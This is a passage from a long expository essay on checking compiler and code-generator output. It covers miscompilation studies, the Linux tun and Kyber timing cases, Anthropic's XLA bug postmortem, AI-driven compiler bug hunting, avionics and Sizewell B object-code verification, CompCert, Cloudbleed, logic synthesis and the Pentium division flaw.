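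The study probably understates the danger somewhat. About 13 percent of the test runs crashed for unrelated reasons, and a package's tests cover only what its developers thought to test. Marcozzi and colleagues also did not consider security. Even so, for ordinary software, miscompilation seems to add very little to the mistakes programmers have already made in the source. It helps that compilers have many users, since a bug that broke popular software would presumably not last long.

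More recently, Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) found something similar in *Proving the Wrong Program*, which examined systems that produce a cryptographic proof that a compiled program ran correctly. Such a proof covers the binary, so it would certify the results of a miscompilation too. Between July 2024 and September 2026, LLVM's developers fixed at least 124 miscompilations that could plausibly affect Rust programs. Tan and colleagues built 13 existing programs with faulty and corrected compilers. The binaries were identical in 447 of 552 comparisons, and in the rest the programs either had the same code or gave the same results on every input tried. But a contributor can deliberately cause a miscompilation by submitting a harmless-looking change that is correct in the source and goes wrong only when a faulty compiler translates it.

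### When the compiler follows the rules and the program still fails

In 2009 the Linux kernel contained these lines, slightly shortened here, in its tun driver, which handles virtual network connections:

```
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

The variable `tun` should hold the address of a record describing the connection. If there is no connection, it holds zero, which C calls a null pointer. The second line tests for this, and the third returns an error. But the first line has already read from the record. Reading through a null pointer is undefined behavior, which a compiler may assume never happens. Since the first line reads through `tun`, GCC assumed that `tun` was not null and deleted the test.

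Normally the first line would have crashed when `tun` was null. On some systems, however, an attacker could place data at address zero, so the read succeeded and, without the test, the kernel went on to use the attacker's data. In July 2009 the security researcher Brad Spengler published a program that used this to take complete control of a machine. The kernel developers moved the read below the test and began compiling the kernel with an option that makes GCC keep such tests.

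GCC had followed the rules of C, so none of the usual checks would have helped. Csmith deliberately avoids undefined behavior, and CompCert's theorem does not cover what a program does once it has gone wrong. A very careful reader of the source could have noticed that the lines were in the wrong order, but a reader of the object code would have had a better chance of finding the error, because the test was missing there. Yang and colleagues mention a similar case in which a routine change to the source of Google's Native Client, which was meant to confine untrusted programs, led the compiler to remove a safety check.

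Cryptography has a related problem with timing. If a program takes slightly longer when a bit of the secret key is 1, an attacker who measures enough runs can work out the key. Programmers therefore avoid choosing between two actions based on a secret. They use arithmetic instead, such as combining a number with a mask of all zeros or all ones, so that the processor does the same work either way.

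In 2024 Antoon Purnal, of the security company PQShield, reported that some versions of Clang undid this in the reference code for Kyber, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. With certain settings, Clang inferred that the mask had only two possible values and replaced the arithmetic with a jump that depended on a secret bit. Purnal's demonstration recovered a full secret key in about ten minutes by timing the program on the same machine. The compiled code still produced correct outputs, so differential testing would have missed the problem. The developers moved the critical step into a separate file to keep the optimizer from analyzing it together with the code that used it, but optimization across files can remove that protection. A proof can cover timing if the theorem includes it, and in 2020 Gilles Barthe and colleagues proved that a modified CompCert preserves this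 kind of protection against timing attacks.

### The bug that degraded Claude

A compiler bug also contributed to several weeks of poor answers from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in August and September 2025. Claude writes text by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing at random among the likely ones. Some of Anthropic's servers use TPUs, chips designed by Google, and a compiler called XLA produces the instructions for these chips.

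Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most probable token was sometimes missing from the list of candidates. They added a workaround and later concluded that the cause was a difference in precision. Claude's code calculated the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but XLA converted some of the operations to 32 bits because the chips handle those faster. Two parts of the calculation could then produce different most probable tokens. XLA's default settings permit this conversion, so it was not a compiler bug.

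In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed a rewrite that dealt with the precision problem, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a compiler bug that the engineers didn't know about. The code that ran Claude used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and with certain settings and numbers of simultaneous requests, the compiled version returned completely wrong results. The same request could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

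Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. Users reported problems, but two unrelated faults were active at the same time, so the reports didn't point to any one cause. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. The engineers first identified the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change on that model on September 4. They then recognized the same pattern in complaints about Claude Opus 3 and reversed the change there on September 12. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs.

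The engineers reduced the fault to a short piece of code that gave correct results on an ordinary processor, and sent it to the XLA team. Anthropic also switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, accepting a small loss of speed. Its main safeguard against future faults was more sensitive evaluation, run continuously on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a software developer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of ordinary automated tests for the code. His criticism was reasonable, because comparing results on two kinds of chip is a form of differential testing, but such tests might still have missed a fault this erratic. As with FORTRAN in 1957, it was largely customers who discovered the compiler error.

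### AI joins the search

AI has since made it much easier to look for compiler bugs. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026), a compiler engineer, describes spending a few weeks in January 2026 building a random tester with an AI coding tool, which found five bugs in one part of LLVM. In May he had a newer model write a tester for ptxas, the compiler that produces the final instructions for NVIDIA's graphics chips, and he never looked at the tester's code. Within three days it had found 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, and a week later about 80, though some of these probably share a cause.

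He then had teams of AI agents read LLVM's source code and look for mistakes. They reported a bug every four minutes in the part that serves AMD's graphics chips, and almost two a minute in the part for ordinary PC processors. He spent more than $10,000 in one afternoon. Some of the reports were wrong, and the bugs were less serious on average than those from random testing. But one of the 30 or so he had examined was frightening: LLVM could split a write to memory that must happen all at once into two writes, which would very occasionally corrupt data. Random testing would have had great difficulty finding this bug.

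Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find bugs that don't cause a crash, and the simplest ones worked best. One was to have Claude try to prove a program correct, since every place where the proof fails may indicate a bug. According to Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026), this method exposed a flaw in the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The flaw was more than seven years old and let the compiler wrongly accept a five-line program that could read memory after releasing it.

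Random testing still finds bugs that AI reviewers miss. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses on V8, the part of its Chrome browser that compiles and runs web scripts. In six months, an AI system found 45 security flaws and a random tester found 37, with an overlap of 25 percent. Further experiments suggested that the true overlap was closer to 60 percent, which still leaves many flaws that only one of the tools could find. Language models can also improve random testing. *Discovering 100+ Compiler Defects in 72 Hours* (2026) reports 106 bugs in GCC and LLVM from a three-day run, and developers had confirmed 76 of them.

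Fixing compiler bugs has been harder to automate. For *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), LLVM developers reviewed AI-written fixes for bugs in the compiler's optimizations and judged that the leading models of early 2026 had correctly fixed fewer than 21 percent of them. Newer models probably do better, but a bad fix in a compiler can damage any program built with it.

AI can also write the proofs. CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Rinard (2026) had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write an entire compiler called Axon and machine-checked proofs that Axon generates correct code. He argues that nobody needs to read any part of the compiler that a proof covers, though his development process still includes testing and audits.

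## Why did aviation and nuclear power keep checking machine code?

Makers of flight controls and reactor shutdown systems have to convince a regulator that a program is correct before it goes into service. They can't wait for users to report miscompilations, the way IBM did with FORTRAN. So they kept checking object code for decades after most programmers had stopped, though rarely by reading a whole program.

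### The rule about untraceable code

The main standard for software in civil aircraft is DO-178, whose version B dates from 1992 and version C from 2011. Its strictest category, Level A, covers software whose failure could endanger the whole flight. Under the standard, developers must be able to trace each piece of the program to the requirement it comes from. At Level A, this extends to the machine instructions. If the compiler produces instructions that developers cannot trace directly to the source code, they have to find those instructions and verify them separately.

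The reason for the rule lies in how engineers measure testing. Suppose the source contains this line:

```
if (on_ground && slow)
```

Level A requires a pair of tests in which only `on_ground` changes and the result changes with it, and another pair that does the same for `slow`. Testing the line once with a true result and once with a false one isn't enough. Engineers usually measure this coverage on the source code, so if the compiler has added a branch, the tests can achieve full source coverage without ever running it.

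Compilers add branches even when they aren't optimizing. LDRA's *The significance of Object Code Verification* describes running a short routine through a commercial compiler with optimization off. A test call left some of the object code unexecuted, and the tester needed more tests to reach it. LDRA sells tools for this work, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but even the first FORTRAN compiler added instructions that matched nothing in the source.

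DO-178B allows optimization, but optimized object code is much harder to trace, so a developer who uses an optimizer must either do extra verification on the output or get the compiler qualified. A tool is qualified when a regulator accepts that it is reliable enough for engineers to skip checks on its output.

Qualification is hardest for development tools, such as compilers and code generators, because they can put an error into the program, whereas a verification tool, such as one that measures test coverage, can only miss one. Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues write in *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* that qualifying a development tool takes planning, documentation and verification comparable to those of the flight software itself. A company that buys a compiler does not have the vendor's development records and doesn't know the compiler's inner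 workings well enough to make up for their absence. A good record with other customers doesn't help much either, because aviation does not accept experience as validation for tools this critical.

### How Airbus made the compiler predictable

Bedin França and his co-authors, several of whom worked at Airbus, described the company's practice in 2011. Engineers drew the flight control program in SCADE, a graphical language, using a limited set of symbols such as additions, filters and delays. Airbus's own code generator turned the diagrams into C, and a purchased compiler turned the C into object code. The program could run to a million lines, and the developers had to code and verify it within a few days. Verifying all the object code after each compilation would have been far too slow and expensive.

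Airbus therefore banned all compiler optimization and restricted the code generator so that each symbol always produced one of a few known patterns of instructions. Engineers tested every pattern once, to the coverage that Level A requires. After each compilation, they only had to check that every symbol in the new object code matched one of its tested patterns, which a program could do automatically. Because the generated code consisted entirely of these patterns, the pattern tests covered all of it. Those tests could not show that the patterns worked together, so Airbus also ran the complete program on the real flight computer, which tested the compiler, assembler and linker as well.

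One of the simplest symbols adds two numbers. Without optimization, it becomes four instructions:

```
lfd   f3, 8(r1)     # load the first number from memory
lfd   f4, 16(r1)    # load the second number
fadd  f5, f4, f3    # add them
stfd  f5, 24(r1)    # store the sum in memory
```

In a real program, an earlier symbol has often just calculated the inputs and a later one is about to use the sum. An optimizing compiler notices this and keeps all three numbers in registers, which leaves one instruction:

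```
fadd  f5, f4, f3
```

This is faster and equally correct, but it makes the pattern method unworkable. The optimizer may keep or drop each load and the store, depending on the neighboring symbols, so this one addition can take eight forms, not counting the choice of registers. More complicated symbols have many more forms, and engineers can no longer list and test them all in advance.

The ban also helped Airbus calculate timing. A flight control program must finish each cycle before a deadline, so engineers need an upper limit on its running time, called the worst-case execution time. Airbus computed this limit with a tool that sometimes needed hints about loops or the contents of registers. Because the patterns were fixed, the engineers knew which instructions needed a hint and could generate the hints automatically.

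To find out what the ban cost, Bedin França and colleagues compiled about 2,500 files from a realistic prototype in several ways. They compared the results with unoptimized code from the commercial compiler:

| Compiler | Code size | Cache reads | Cache writes | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | −25.7% | −76.4% | −65.1% | −12.0% |
| Commercial, optimized except for its use of registers | +0.8% | +19.9% | +23.4% | −0.5% |
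| Commercial, fully optimized | −38.2% | −81.8% | −76.6% | −18.4% |

Almost all of the gain came from using registers better. CompCert, the compiler with a proof of correctness, gave about two thirds of the speedup that the commercial optimizer did. Worst-case time fell much less than memory traffic, partly because some parts of the program spend most of their time reading hardware signals, which no compiler can speed up.

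An 18 percent saving would help a flight computer only if the program were short of time, and Airbus had evidently managed without it. The pattern method looks like a good tradeoff, because it gave up some speed for a check that covered every generated instruction and took almost no human effort after the first round of tests. It worked only because Airbus built its program from a small set of symbols, and a team with a million lines of varied handwritten C could not have copied it.

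### What engineers read when a tool writes the source

Airbus used a tool to generate the C itself from diagrams. Because Airbus had qualified this generator as a development tool, engineers could review the diagrams as the source without also reviewing the generated C against them. Ansys, which now sells SCADE, offers a commercial generator that customers can qualify in the same way.

Simulink, a widely used modeling system from MathWorks, achieves the same goal with a code generator that is not qualified. A separate program, Simulink Code Inspector, compares the generated C with the model and reports any part of one that has no match in the other. This is a form of translation validation. A checker is easier to get accepted than a generator because a faulty checker can't put an error into the product.

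Either route can remove most of the manual reviews of source code against the design and coding rules, and a qualified generator can also reduce the testing of individual routines. Engineers must still review the model against the requirements and test the finished program on the aircraft's own hardware. They must also check the output of the C compiler, which translates the generated source into object code.

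A tool that translates diagrams faithfully also carries their mistakes into the code. Mistakes made that early in a project generally do the most harm, according to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group that advised Britain's nuclear safety authorities. Moving reviewers' attention from C to diagrams therefore probably improved safety as well as saving time, since an expert in flight control can judge a diagram more easily than a thousand lines of C.

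### The memory chips at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, on the east coast of England, is Britain's only pressurized water reactor and began commercial operation in September 1995. Its primary protection system's only job is to shut the reactor down when the measurements look dangerous. It has four separate sets of sensors and computers, called guardlines. Each decides independently whether to shut down, and dedicated circuits take a majority vote.

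The software had about 100,000 lines, excluding comments and some support programs, according to an International Atomic Energy Agency report quoted in The Shape of Code's *Street cred has no place in guidelines for nuclear power stations* (2013). Each guardline also held around 100,000 lines of configuration and calibration data. Littlewood's group warned that such data are "just another form of software", because changing a number can change what the system does.

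Britain's nuclear inspectorate would not let the software at the Sizewell B plant operate until the plant's operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case, according to *Sizewell B*, a ministerial answer in Hansard, Parliament's official record. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough. Several firms examined the software for Nuclear Electric's safety case. One reviewed the design documents and source code, another analyzed the source code mathematically, and Rolls-Royce and Associates ran about 55,000 randomly generated tests.

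None of the work on source code could show that the compiler had translated it correctly. Nuclear Electric therefore set out to prove that the binary code stored in the system's memory chips (PROMs) did the same thing as the source. Pavey and Winsborrow describe the technique, which they call "highly automated", in *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents* (1993).

*Fallstudie* (Ulbrich, 2024), a German university lecture, explains the steps. Engineers cannot recover the original source from a binary, because compilation discards too much information. Nuclear Electric therefore translated both the source and the binary into the language of MALPAS, a set of analysis tools from the same British defense laboratory that had developed the VIPER microprocessor. A translator converted the source, which was mostly in a simple language called PL/M-86. The engineers read the binary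 out of the chips, turned it back into assembly language, and used a table of names from the source to work out which memory address held which variable. Then they translated the assembly language into the MALPAS language.

The next step was to pair each source statement with the instructions that carried it out, using landmarks such as loops, branches and calls to other routines. If a source statement set `X` to `Y + 1`, MALPAS treated it as a claim that `X` must afterwards equal the old value of `Y` plus one. It then worked out algebraically what the paired instructions did to `X` and checked whether the claim held. If every claim held, the source and the binary were equivalent.

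The method had gaps. Pairing the statements often required human help, and the tool that recovered the assembly language could not handle floating-point instructions. MALPAS treated all whole numbers alike, whether the processor stored them in 8, 16 or 32 binary digits. When a program adds one to 255, a counter stored in 8 binary digits returns to 0, but an ordinary whole number becomes 256. Where the difference mattered, engineers had to put it in by hand.

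The comparison found 11 discrepancies between source and binary, one of which turned out to be a serious compiler defect. Ulbrich takes this count from a 2001 doctoral thesis by Darren Buttle and adds that the results leaked out without official publication. The mathematical analysis of the source, by contrast, produced about 2,000 comments, none of which revealed a possible malfunction of the protection system. About 40 percent of the comments led to changes in the requirements or specifications, and 8 percent led to minor changes in the source. It is not clear from Ulbrich's account whether the compiler defect could have prevented a shutdown.

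Ulbrich estimates that the verification took about 250 person-years, of which the comparison was only one part; Westinghouse had already invested about as much before that. Littlewood and colleagues complained that recent British experience had been "very expensive" for the modest level of reliability that regulators finally accepted. Optimization would have made the comparison much harder or even impossible, because unrolling a loop removes one of the landmarks needed to pair the statements.

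The approach has nevertheless survived in part. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that the engineering firm Atkins chose MALPAS to verify the protection software of Hinkley Point C, Britain's next nuclear plant. The article calls this the biggest formal proof yet attempted with the tool.

### Why the operator claimed only 1 in 1,000

After all this work, Nuclear Electric claimed only that the primary system would fail at most once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed it. Ulbrich gives design targets of 1 in 1,000 for a single guardline and 1 in 10,000 for the four together. Having four guardlines protected well against a broken sensor or a fire in one room, but much less well against a software fault, because they all ran the same programs and so shared any mistake in them.

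Littlewood's group explained why nobody could justify claiming much more. When a bridge or a pump passes a test at one load, engineers learn something about how it will behave at slightly different loads. But software is discontinuous, so a program can work for one input and fail badly for the next. The group argued that engineers must assume even fairly small programs contain design faults. Britain's limit for claims about software was then 1 in 10,000, and supporting even that figure by testing alone takes a very long time.

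A modest claim was enough because the plant had a second protection system built from analog circuits, with no computer. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million demands. Littlewood and colleagues warned against assuming that two pieces of software fail independently, since different programmers often make similar mistakes. A very simple hard-wired system is a better second system because engineers can plausibly argue that it has no design faults of certain kinds.

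The government told Parliament in June 1989 that the computers were to protect against all faults and the backup system only against the more likely ones (Hansard 1989), so the plant depended on the software alone for the rarest faults. The Independent reported that a professional society had written a letter calling it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. Brian Wichmann, who chaired the society's group on safety-critical software, conceded that Nuclear Electric had "done a good job" but doubted that anyone could rely on so much code.

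Boeing guarded against compiler faults in another way on the 777, which entered service in the same year as Sizewell B. Each of its three main flight control computers contains three different makes of processor. The processors all run the same program, written in Ada, but a different compiler translated it for each make. If one compiler made a mistake, the other two processors should still agree and outvote the one running the faulty code. This is the same idea as differential testing, except that the comparison continues throughout the flight. It does not protect against a mistake in the shared source code, because all three compilers would carry that mistake into the machine code.

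### Has a compiler ever caused an accident?

In October 1997 Darren Buttle, then working on verified compilation at the University of York, asked an internet newsgroup for evidence that compilers had gone wrong. In *Erroneous Compilations*, Buttle (1997) wrote that there was plenty of research on compiling correctly but little documentation of compilers that didn't. The group's moderator replied that real compilers certainly have bugs. Four years later, Buttle's thesis supplied one of the best examples, the defect at Sizewell B.

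There is no well-known case of investigators tracing an aircraft or reactor accident to a miscompilation. The closest thing to a near miss was at Sizewell B, where engineers found the defect before the reactor started. This clean record may mean that the checks caught the dangerous faults. It could also mean that the danger was small to begin with, since compilers have fewer chances to go wrong when they compile simple programs without optimization, and even in ordinary software, Marcozzi and colleagues found that compiler bugs rarely did any harm. Or investigators may have missed some cases, because miscompilations can cause sporadic failures that are very hard to track down.

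The miscompilations that Csmith exposed in compilers for safety-critical systems justify checking machine code, even though accidents don't. A fault in a flight control program could also appear in every aircraft of a type on the same day, so even a small risk is worth some expense to reduce.

It is harder to say how much expense the checking justified. Airbus's automatic matching seems easy to defend. The case for the checking at Sizewell B is weaker, because Nuclear Electric spent a great deal and could still claim only a modest level of reliability. The requirements and specifications there needed far more correction than the compiler's output did, and the company might have done more good by spending some of the money on them earlier.

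### How a compiler earned certification credit

CompCert first received industrial approval in nuclear power. The German company MTU builds diesel engines that drive emergency generators when a nuclear plant loses outside power. If the generators fail to start, the plant may be unable to cool its reactor. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues describe in *CompCert* (2018) how MTU switched to CompCert to compile the engines' control software.

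MTU's old compiler had a long record of successful use, but new bugs still turned up from time to time. MTU had to assess each one, and sometimes change the source code and the checklists for reviewing it. When the vendor stopped supporting that version, MTU could either pay for checks on whether newly discovered bugs also affected it, or pay to qualify a newer version. MTU had also run the old compiler with optimization off, for the same reason as Airbus.

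To qualify CompCert under IEC 60880, an international standard for nuclear software, MTU divided the work into three parts. A test suite covered the preprocessor, which expands abbreviations in the source code before compilation. CompCert's proof covered most of the compilation. For the last steps, assembly and linking, a tool called Valex disassembled the finished program and checked it against the instructions CompCert had generated. The proof doesn't cover programs with undefined behavior, so MTU used another tool, Astrée, to show that the program had none.

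The switch required only one change to the source. With optimization now on, worst-case processor load fell by about 28 percent and stack memory use by about 40 percent. The speed gain was larger than in Airbus's trial, but the programs and processors differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. MTU's approval process also gave weight to experience with a tool, which made its regulator's demands somewhat easier to meet than aviation's.

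Airbus had seen in 2011 that it might replace the ban on optimization with a proof that the compiler always preserves a program's meaning. Engineers could then test one pattern for each symbol and rely on the proof for all the variations that an optimizer produces. The certification authorities would first have to accept the proof, and Bedin França and colleagues expected that to take intensive effort.

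The CompCert compiler took about 15 years to qualify for use on an aircraft. In March 2026 its developers reported that it had passed qualification for a new multi-function computer on the ATR 42 and 72, which are regional turboprops. For the first time, a company could claim certification credit under DO-178C, the current version of the avionics software standard, for using a particular compiler on critical software. AbsInt, the German company that sells CompCert, did the work with guidance from Airbus.

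AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) explains that the credit lets developers replace some tests of the object code with a proof that the source meets its detailed requirements, even with optimization on. This depends on proving things about the source, which many teams still don't do. Qualification also applies to one project at a time, so the next aircraft maker that wants the credit will have to make its own case to the authorities, though AbsInt sells a kit that reduces the work.

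## What replaced reading for generated parsers, circuits and cryptography?

Airbus's engineers reviewed SCADE diagrams and used a tool to generate the C code. Other communities use generators to produce parsers, the gates of a chip and the arithmetic code inside encryption. People in each community still read the generator's input, but they check its output in very different ways. Programmers mostly test their parsers, chip designers use software to compare the gates with the description they were generated from, and some cryptographers prove the code correct.

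### How a parser generator works

A parser is the part of a program that works out the structure of its input, for example which parts of a web page are tags and which are text. Writing one by hand is tedious, because the code has to handle every character that could come next at every point. In the 1970s Stephen Johnson of Bell Labs created yacc, a program that writes parsers. The programmer supplies a grammar, a set of rules such as "a sum can be a sum followed by a plus sign and a product", and yacc turns it into tables of numbers. When the finished parser reaches the `*` in `2 + 3 * 4`, it looks up that symbol and its own current state in a table. The entry means "read on", so the parser doesn't add 2 and 3 first.

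Ragel, a later tool, can write jumps instead of tables. For a whole number followed by a semicolon, part of its output would look roughly like this:

```
st1:
    if ( ++p == pe )
        goto _test_eof1;
    if ( *p == 59 )
        goto st2;
    if ( 48 <= *p && *p <= 57 )
        goto st1;
    goto st0;
```

Here `p` is the position of the current character and `pe` is the position just past the end of the text. The code moves forward one character and checks whether the text has run out. If it hasn't, a semicolon (character code 59) leads to state 2, a digit (codes 48 to 57) leads back to state 1, and anything else is an error. One state is easy to follow, but a parser for web pages can have more than a thousand.

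Programmers read the grammar instead of the generated parser, and try the parser on examples. Yacc, a parser generator, also warns them when it can't determine which of two rules to apply. But programmers attach small pieces of their own code to the rules, and the generator copies these into the parser without checking that they are right.

### How Cloudflare leaked other people's data

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors, and can alter pages, for example to hide email addresses from spammers. In February 2017 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, noticed that some of these pages contained pieces of other people's traffic, including cookies and other private data. In *Incident report on memory leak caused by Cloudflare parser bug*, Cloudflare (2017) traced the leak, which became known as Cloudbleed, to a parser generated with Ragel that it had used for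 years.

The trouble began when a page ended in an unfinished tag:

```
<script type=
```

These 13 characters occupy positions 0 to 12, so `pe` is 13. After the last character, `p` moves to 13 and the parser finds that the tag is incomplete. It then runs code that Cloudflare's programmers had written for this error, which jumps to another state. Every such jump begins by adding one to `p`, so the programmers should first have moved `p` back to 12 with a Ragel command called `fhold`. They had done so in the code for a complete attribute but not in the code for a broken one. As a result, `p` goes from 13 to 14. The generated test checks only whether `p` equals 13, so the parser continues past the end of the page and treats whatever is in memory there as more of the page.

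The fault in the old parser had been harmless for years. The server divided pages into blocks of memory, and an empty block used to follow the last block of text, so the parser treated an unfinished tag as one that might continue and never ran the faulty code. Cloudflare then began moving to a new parser. With both parsers in use, the last block of text was marked as the last, and the faulty code ran. The engineers had spent hours checking the new parser for security problems and it had none.

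The leak was worst between February 13 and 18, when about one request in 3.3 million may have leaked memory. Search engines had saved leaked data from 770 web addresses. Cloudflare stopped most of the leak 47 minutes after it received the details by switching off the feature mainly responsible.

Cloudflare accepted the blame and said that Ragel had no bug. That is fair, since the missing command was in the file Cloudflare's programmers wrote, where a careful reader could have found it. But if the generated code had tested whether `p` was equal to *or greater than* `pe`, it would have stopped the leak despite the mistake.

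The company added the missing command and put a check before every read in the generated code, so that a parser that tries to read past the end of its buffer now stops and records an error. One team tested the code with random input, and another built tests from malformed pages found on the web. A third team read the generated C by hand. So the people responsible for a generated parser went back to reading it, at least for a while, after their tests had missed the bug.

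### From drawing gates to describing circuits

A logic gate is a small circuit that computes a simple function of its inputs. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Until the 1980s most chip designers chose the gates and drew the connections themselves. Logic synthesis programs replaced this work by generating the list of gates from a description of what the circuit should do.

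IBM had a program to check chip designs before it had one to generate them. In the late 1970s its designers described each chip twice, once as a flow chart of its behavior and once as gates, and a program proved that the two agreed. The designers complained about the duplicate work, and John Darringer, an IBM researcher, wondered why a program couldn't produce the gates from the flow chart. In the Computer History Museum's *John Darringer Oral History* (2012), he recalls that many managers were sure this was impossible because others had tried.

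One of Darringer's first three synthesized chips needed one circuit fewer than the designer's own version. The designer didn't believe it and went through all 20 or 25 pages of the generated diagrams. He complained that they were unreadable, with machine-made names and a layout he disliked, but eventually agreed that the result was correct. Darringer's colleague Louise Trevillyan, who had worked on optimizing compilers, then spent a lot of time making the diagrams readable, and found that designers disagreed about what counted as readable. In the early 1980s a short-staffed manager tried synthesis on a project with 100 chips, and the program produced 96 of them without manual work. By the late 1980s IBM used it for essentially all its chips.

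Other companies got the technology mainly from Synopsys, which Aart de Geus and colleagues from General Electric founded in 1986. In a Computer History Museum oral history (2013), de Geus describes a trial for the computer maker Sun in about 1988. Within minutes his program made one of Sun's finished circuits 30 percent smaller and 30 percent faster. The first reaction was "This is wrong", much as some FORTRAN users had thought the compiler's best code must be a mistake. Two or three weeks later Sun's engineers reported that the circuit worked.

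Some designers feared for their jobs. De Geus, who was selling synthesis tools, says the companies that adopted synthesis did so well that his salespeople moved on from those that wanted to argue about it. The designers' fears had some basis. In SemiWiki's *20 Questions with Wally Rhines*, Rhines, another industry executive, says that developers who wrote descriptions of circuits gradually displaced engineers who were used to drawing them.

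### How to compare gates with a description

Suppose a designer wants a circuit that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ:

```
out = (a != b)
```

A synthesis program that has only NAND gates available might produce this list:

```
n1  = NAND(a, b)
n2  = NAND(a, n1)
n3  = NAND(b, n1)
out = NAND(n2, n3)
```

Few people would recognize the description in these four lines. An equivalence checker has to show that the two agree for every input, and here there are only four cases:

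| a | b | n1 | n2 | n3 | Gates give | Description gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the program had connected the third gate to `a` instead of `b`, the gates would give 0 in the second row, and the checker would report the inputs 0 and 1 as a counterexample.

A truth table for a circuit with 100 inputs would have about 10³⁰ rows, so checkers instead convert both versions of the circuit into a standard form that is identical whenever they compute the same function, or use a solver to search for an input that makes their outputs differ. They also break a chip into the pieces of logic between its storage elements and compare these one at a time. This is a form of translation validation and, like comparing generated C with a Simulink model, it cannot catch a mistake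 in the description itself.

### The holes in the Pentium's table

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, divided numbers using a lookup table. At each step it used the first few bits of the divisor and of the remainder to look up the next digit of the answer. Digits could be negative, so the next digit could correct one that was slightly too high. In decimal, someone dividing 87 by 3 might guess 3 for the tens digit. Since 30 × 3 is 90, which is 3 too high, they would then put −1 for the units, giving 30 − 1, or 29. The Pentium did the same in base four with digits from −2 to 2, but it could not correct a digit that was too far off.

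The Pentium's division table had 2,048 entries, and five that should have held a 2 held a 0. When a division reached one of them, the answer was wrong. For 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, a faulty Pentium gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, noticed errors in his work on prime numbers and told other people. Intel had found the flaw months earlier and thought it trivial. After weeks of bad publicity, the company agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

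Nobody could have seen the missing entries just by looking at the chip, because Intel had compressed the table into 112 rows of transistors, probably with a program, and no particular transistor corresponded to a missing entry. In *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff examines a faulty chip under a microscope and works out the table from its transistors. He finds 16 missing entries, 11 of which no division can reach.

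Intel blamed a script that had left out some entries when copying the table into the chip. Shirriff thinks the script copied the table correctly and the table itself was wrong, because the missing entries are exactly the ones that using the wrong boundary in the mathematics would leave out. His explanation fits the evidence better. If he is right, the flaw was also harder to prevent, because comparing the table with the chip would have caught a copying error but not a mathematical one.

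Only about one in 9 billion random divisions on the Pentium went wrong, so ordinary tests had little chance of finding the fault. The chip also contained a circuit that checked the contents of its division lookup table against a stored total. This test would have caught a broken transistor, but it passed the faulty table because the total came from the same wrong values. Intel fixed the fault by filling all the unused entries with 2, which corrected the wrong values and made the table about a third smaller.

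### Intel replaces some testing with proof

Intel then began to verify its arithmetic circuits mathematically. On the Pentium 4, released in 2000, this exposed a multiplication fault that random numbers would trigger about once in 5 × 10²⁰ attempts. At first Intel used proofs on top of full testing, but for the Core i7's execution engine it used them in place of testing, as Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues describe in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009).

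The execution engine, the part of the processor that carries out calculations, had more than 2,700 kinds of internal instruction. An instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. The engineers simulated the circuit with variables in place of 0s and 1s, so a gate receiving `x` and `y` produced an expression such as "x and y". A program could then compare the circuit's final expression with the specification for all inputs at once.

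The team ran some ordinary simulations early on but skipped the usual large campaign of random tests for this part of the chip. The verification took about 20 person-years and a team about as large as a normal testing team, or slightly larger. Three bugs got into the first manufactured chips and had to be fixed before production, fewer than for any other major part of the processor. Tests of the whole chip caught two more that the proofs had missed.

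Kaivola and colleagues explain all five failures. In two cases the engineers hadn't finished the relevant proof in time, and in the other three the specification was wrong. One of the specification errors arose because the circuit and the specification both reused material from an earlier processor, and neither included a change that the designers had intended. The proof had correctly shown that the two agreed. Intel's engineers were reporting on their own success, but listing these failures frankly makes their account more believable.

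### Cryptographic code that comes with a proof

Cryptography depends on arithmetic with very large numbers, where programmers can easily make mistakes that testing will miss. Many methods calculate modulo a prime, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. Programmers choose primes that make this fast. A small example is 97, which is 100 − 3. Since 100 leaves a remainder of 3, anyone reducing a number can multiply its hundreds by 3 and add them to the last two digits:

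- 12 × 9 = 108, which becomes 1 × 3 + 8 = 11.
- 58 × 43 = 2,494, which becomes 24 × 3 + 94 = 166, and then 1 × 3 + 66 = 69.

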